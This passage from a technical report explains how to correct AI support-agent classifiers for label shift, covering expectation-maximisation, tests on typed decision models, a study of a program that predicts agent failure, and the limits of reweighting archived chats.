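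Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage from balancing the training data. A calibrated model that has had no data from the live mix of support cases will also lose its calibration when that mix changes.

### Estimating the mix without labels

If a company has thousands of new chats but no time to label any, it can use expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate the new mix from a classifier's scores alone. EM starts with a guess, usually the archive's mix. It corrects every score with the odds formula, as if the guess were the true mix, then averages the corrected scores to get the next guess. It repeats these two steps until the guess no longer changes.

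Suppose 80% of customers with a dispute open with a worrying message, compared with 10% of those with a routine request. A classifier trained on an archive with 30% disputes gives a chat with a worrying opening a 77% chance of being a dispute, and any other chat an 8.7% chance. Among 1,000 new chats, 121 have worrying openings, the number expected if 3% are disputes. The classifier's average score for these chats is 17.0%, already well below 30%. Correcting the scores to assume that 17.0% of chats are disputes lowers the average to 11.3%, and the correction is then repeated using the new average.

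| Round | Estimated share of disputes |
|---|---|
| Start | 30% |
| 1 | 17.0% |
| 2 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 30 | 3.0% |

The program finds the one mix that would produce the observed number of worrying openings, without identifying which customers have a dispute. In a case this simple, the formula for the AI judge gives the same answer in one step: (12.1% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 3%. With more kinds of case and finer scores, EM uses more of the information than the formula does. In their work on label shift, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which EM with good recalibration consistently beat methods based on error rates.

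EM needs accurate probabilities for every kind of case, including the unlikely ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a less demanding method, which first counts the predictions the classifier is surest of, then works through the rest from most to least certain, updating its estimate of the mix of cases after each. It beat EM on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. However, it relies on the classifier being confident and right about most cases, which may not hold when opening messages are vague.

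All these methods treat any change in the scores as a change in the mix of chats. Suppose a courier is slow one week, and 20% of customers with a routine question open with a worrying message instead of the usual 10%. Disputes are still 3% of chats, but 218 of 1,000 opening messages now look worrying. EM would estimate that 16.9% of chats are disputes, and the corrected agent would expect more conflict because customers with routine questions were impatient.

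### A test on typed decision models

Iqbal and colleagues tested EM on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the user lists rather than text. They used five public datasets: two of requests to digital assistants, and one each of financial news, hateful posts and factual questions. They resampled the test cases to simulate a changed mix. Of the 35 statistical tests they fixed in advance, 20 compared decision models with the general models they came from, and 15 concerned changes in the mix.

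Jev has no known training mix for these tasks, so the researchers started EM from its implicit prior (its average prediction). The correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hateful posts, the two datasets where that error was largest. It made no clear difference on the other three. The reduction on financial news depended somewhat on which mixes the researchers drew. With five other sets of mixes, the error fell by 1.7 to 2.5 points.

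Using labels helped far more. On hateful posts, Jev's average calibration error under changed mixes was 0.271. EM reduced it to 0.254, while bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of that gain came from correcting errors that existed before the mix changed. Temperature scaling alone was less robust to a changed mix than the raw scores were, with its calibration error rising by more in 31 of 35 combinations of system and dataset.

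On financial news, EM worked better when it started from Jev's own average prediction than from the true mix of the original data. Starting from Jev's average lowered its error from 0.107 to 0.089, while starting from the true mix raised it to 0.172. Jev underestimates how common neutral news is, and EM started from the true mix treats that bias as a real change in how common neutral news is. A company that buys a ready-made model should therefore measure the model's average prediction before applying any odds correction.

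Thresholds held up well on average. Jev's error rate among the financial news items it was confident enough to decide rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% when the mix changed. But one simulated change raised its error rate on hateful posts by 22 points, so an individual company could see far worse results than the average.

Corrections of this type could not fix some mistakes, because Jev gave the right answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset. The simulation also favoured EM because the cases of each kind stayed the same, as the method assumes. Iqbal and colleagues warn that real changes often alter the cases as well.

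Companies that do collect labels can use them to train a model instead. On hateful posts, a fine-tuned classifier became more accurate than Jev with somewhere between 100 and 250 labels. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, it was not clearly more accurate than Jev even with nearly 15,000 labels. Support desks usually handle many kinds of request, but separating routine cases from exceptions takes only two categories, so a few hundred labels may help a lot with that task.

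### A test on predicting whether agents will fail

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a prediction closer to escalation. A program monitored AI agents trying to fix software and stopped a run once its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%. The data covered ten models and 500 tasks. Cao trained the program on runs from nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model. Because success rates differ between models, the mix of successes and failures in each test differed from the mix in training.

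When the program predicted failure, its average confidence exceeded the share of correct predictions by 0.106. Correcting for each model's real success rate reduced this gap to 0.042. For predictions of success, the gap fell only from 0.019 to 0.017. Three large gaps remained after the correction:

| Model watched | Prediction | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Success | 0.186 | 0.142 |
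| Claude 4.5 Opus | Failure | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Nearly all of the pooled improvement came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded in every run used to test it. The program made 357 predictions of failure, and all 25 that concerned Gemini 3 Pro were wrong. The correction set that model's chance of failure to zero. For the other nine models, the gap was already about 0.042 before any correction.

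Cao also gave the correction the models' true outcomes, which nobody would know in advance. Wrong base rates cannot explain the remaining gaps, so the signs of success or failure must have meant something different for these models. On a second benchmark, the program made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5-mini, and its gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to confirm the pattern.

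A support team faces the same problem when it replaces its agent but keeps the program that predicts which chats will fail. The new agent's overall success rate is useful, but the team still has to check the predictions on the new agent's chats.

### Applying the corrections to agents that write replies

The correction changed the confidence of Cao's program, which monitored agents, but did not change the agents themselves. The other experiments in this section test classifiers, decision models or estimates of how common something is, not agents that write support replies.

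Such an agent does not normally output a probability that someone could correct. Companies can instead give the decision to a separate classifier, as Intercom does with the router for its agent Fin. They can then correct the classifier's odds and thresholds in the ways described above, while the language model only writes the reply. This should make handoffs more accurate, but it won't stop the model from apologising for problems that don't exist if it learned to do that from old disputes.

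Developers could also get a score by running the agent many times on the same opening message. If 15 of 50 replies treat the customer as having a dispute, the score is 30%, and a labelled sample would show how often customers with that score really have one. But many agents answer almost the same way each time, so most scores would be 0% or 100%. The odds formula can't change those scores, just as it couldn't repair Jev's zeros.

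Asking the agent to state a probability is easier, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model followed a cost rule well when it had a reliable accuracy figure. The developer could correct the stated probability outside the model and return it with an instruction to escalate or answer. It is unknown whether the reply's tone would match the corrected figure.

### Gaps that weights cannot fill

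Reweighting can't add cases that the archive lacks, such as the calm routine questions in the earlier billing example. The company has to start recording such chats or write artificial ones. Artificial chats are quick to make, but they reflect their author's beliefs about ordinary customers, which may come from years of handling disputes.

Selection within one kind of case is harder to notice. Suppose 970 of 1,000 live chats are routine, and 20% of those are complicated. A bot resolves 90% of the simple ones and 20% of the complicated ones. Staff then receive about 78 simple and 155 complicated routine chats, so two thirds of the routine cases in their archive are complicated. Raising the total weight of routine cases to 97% leaves that proportion unchanged. An agent trained on the reweighted archive would learn that most customers are peaceful but that their requests are difficult, and it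 might still hand too many chats over to staff.

If the company has labelled which cases were complicated, it can weight simple and complicated cases separately, as with the calm and angry messages in the billing example. Each extra division makes some weights larger and the effective sample smaller, and weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Even a good correction becomes inaccurate as the mix of chats changes. If 3% of chats are exceptions, a company that labels 1,000 random chats a week has about an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 5.5% from one week to the next. It would miss a rise to 4% about three times in four. Pinterest can detect much smaller changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues add that day-to-day movements in their figures often come less from sampling error than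 from new topics and ambiguous labelling decisions, which larger samples do not fix.

Averaging over several days reduces random noise but delays the response to real changes. In the earlier example, where a bank outage raises complaints from 10% to 40% of messages, a seven-day average would be only about 19% after two days. An agent corrected to that figure would expect less than half the complaints it was receiving. EM could use the new messages immediately, but customers with routine questions may also write more anxiously during an outage, and EM would then count some of their messages as complaints.
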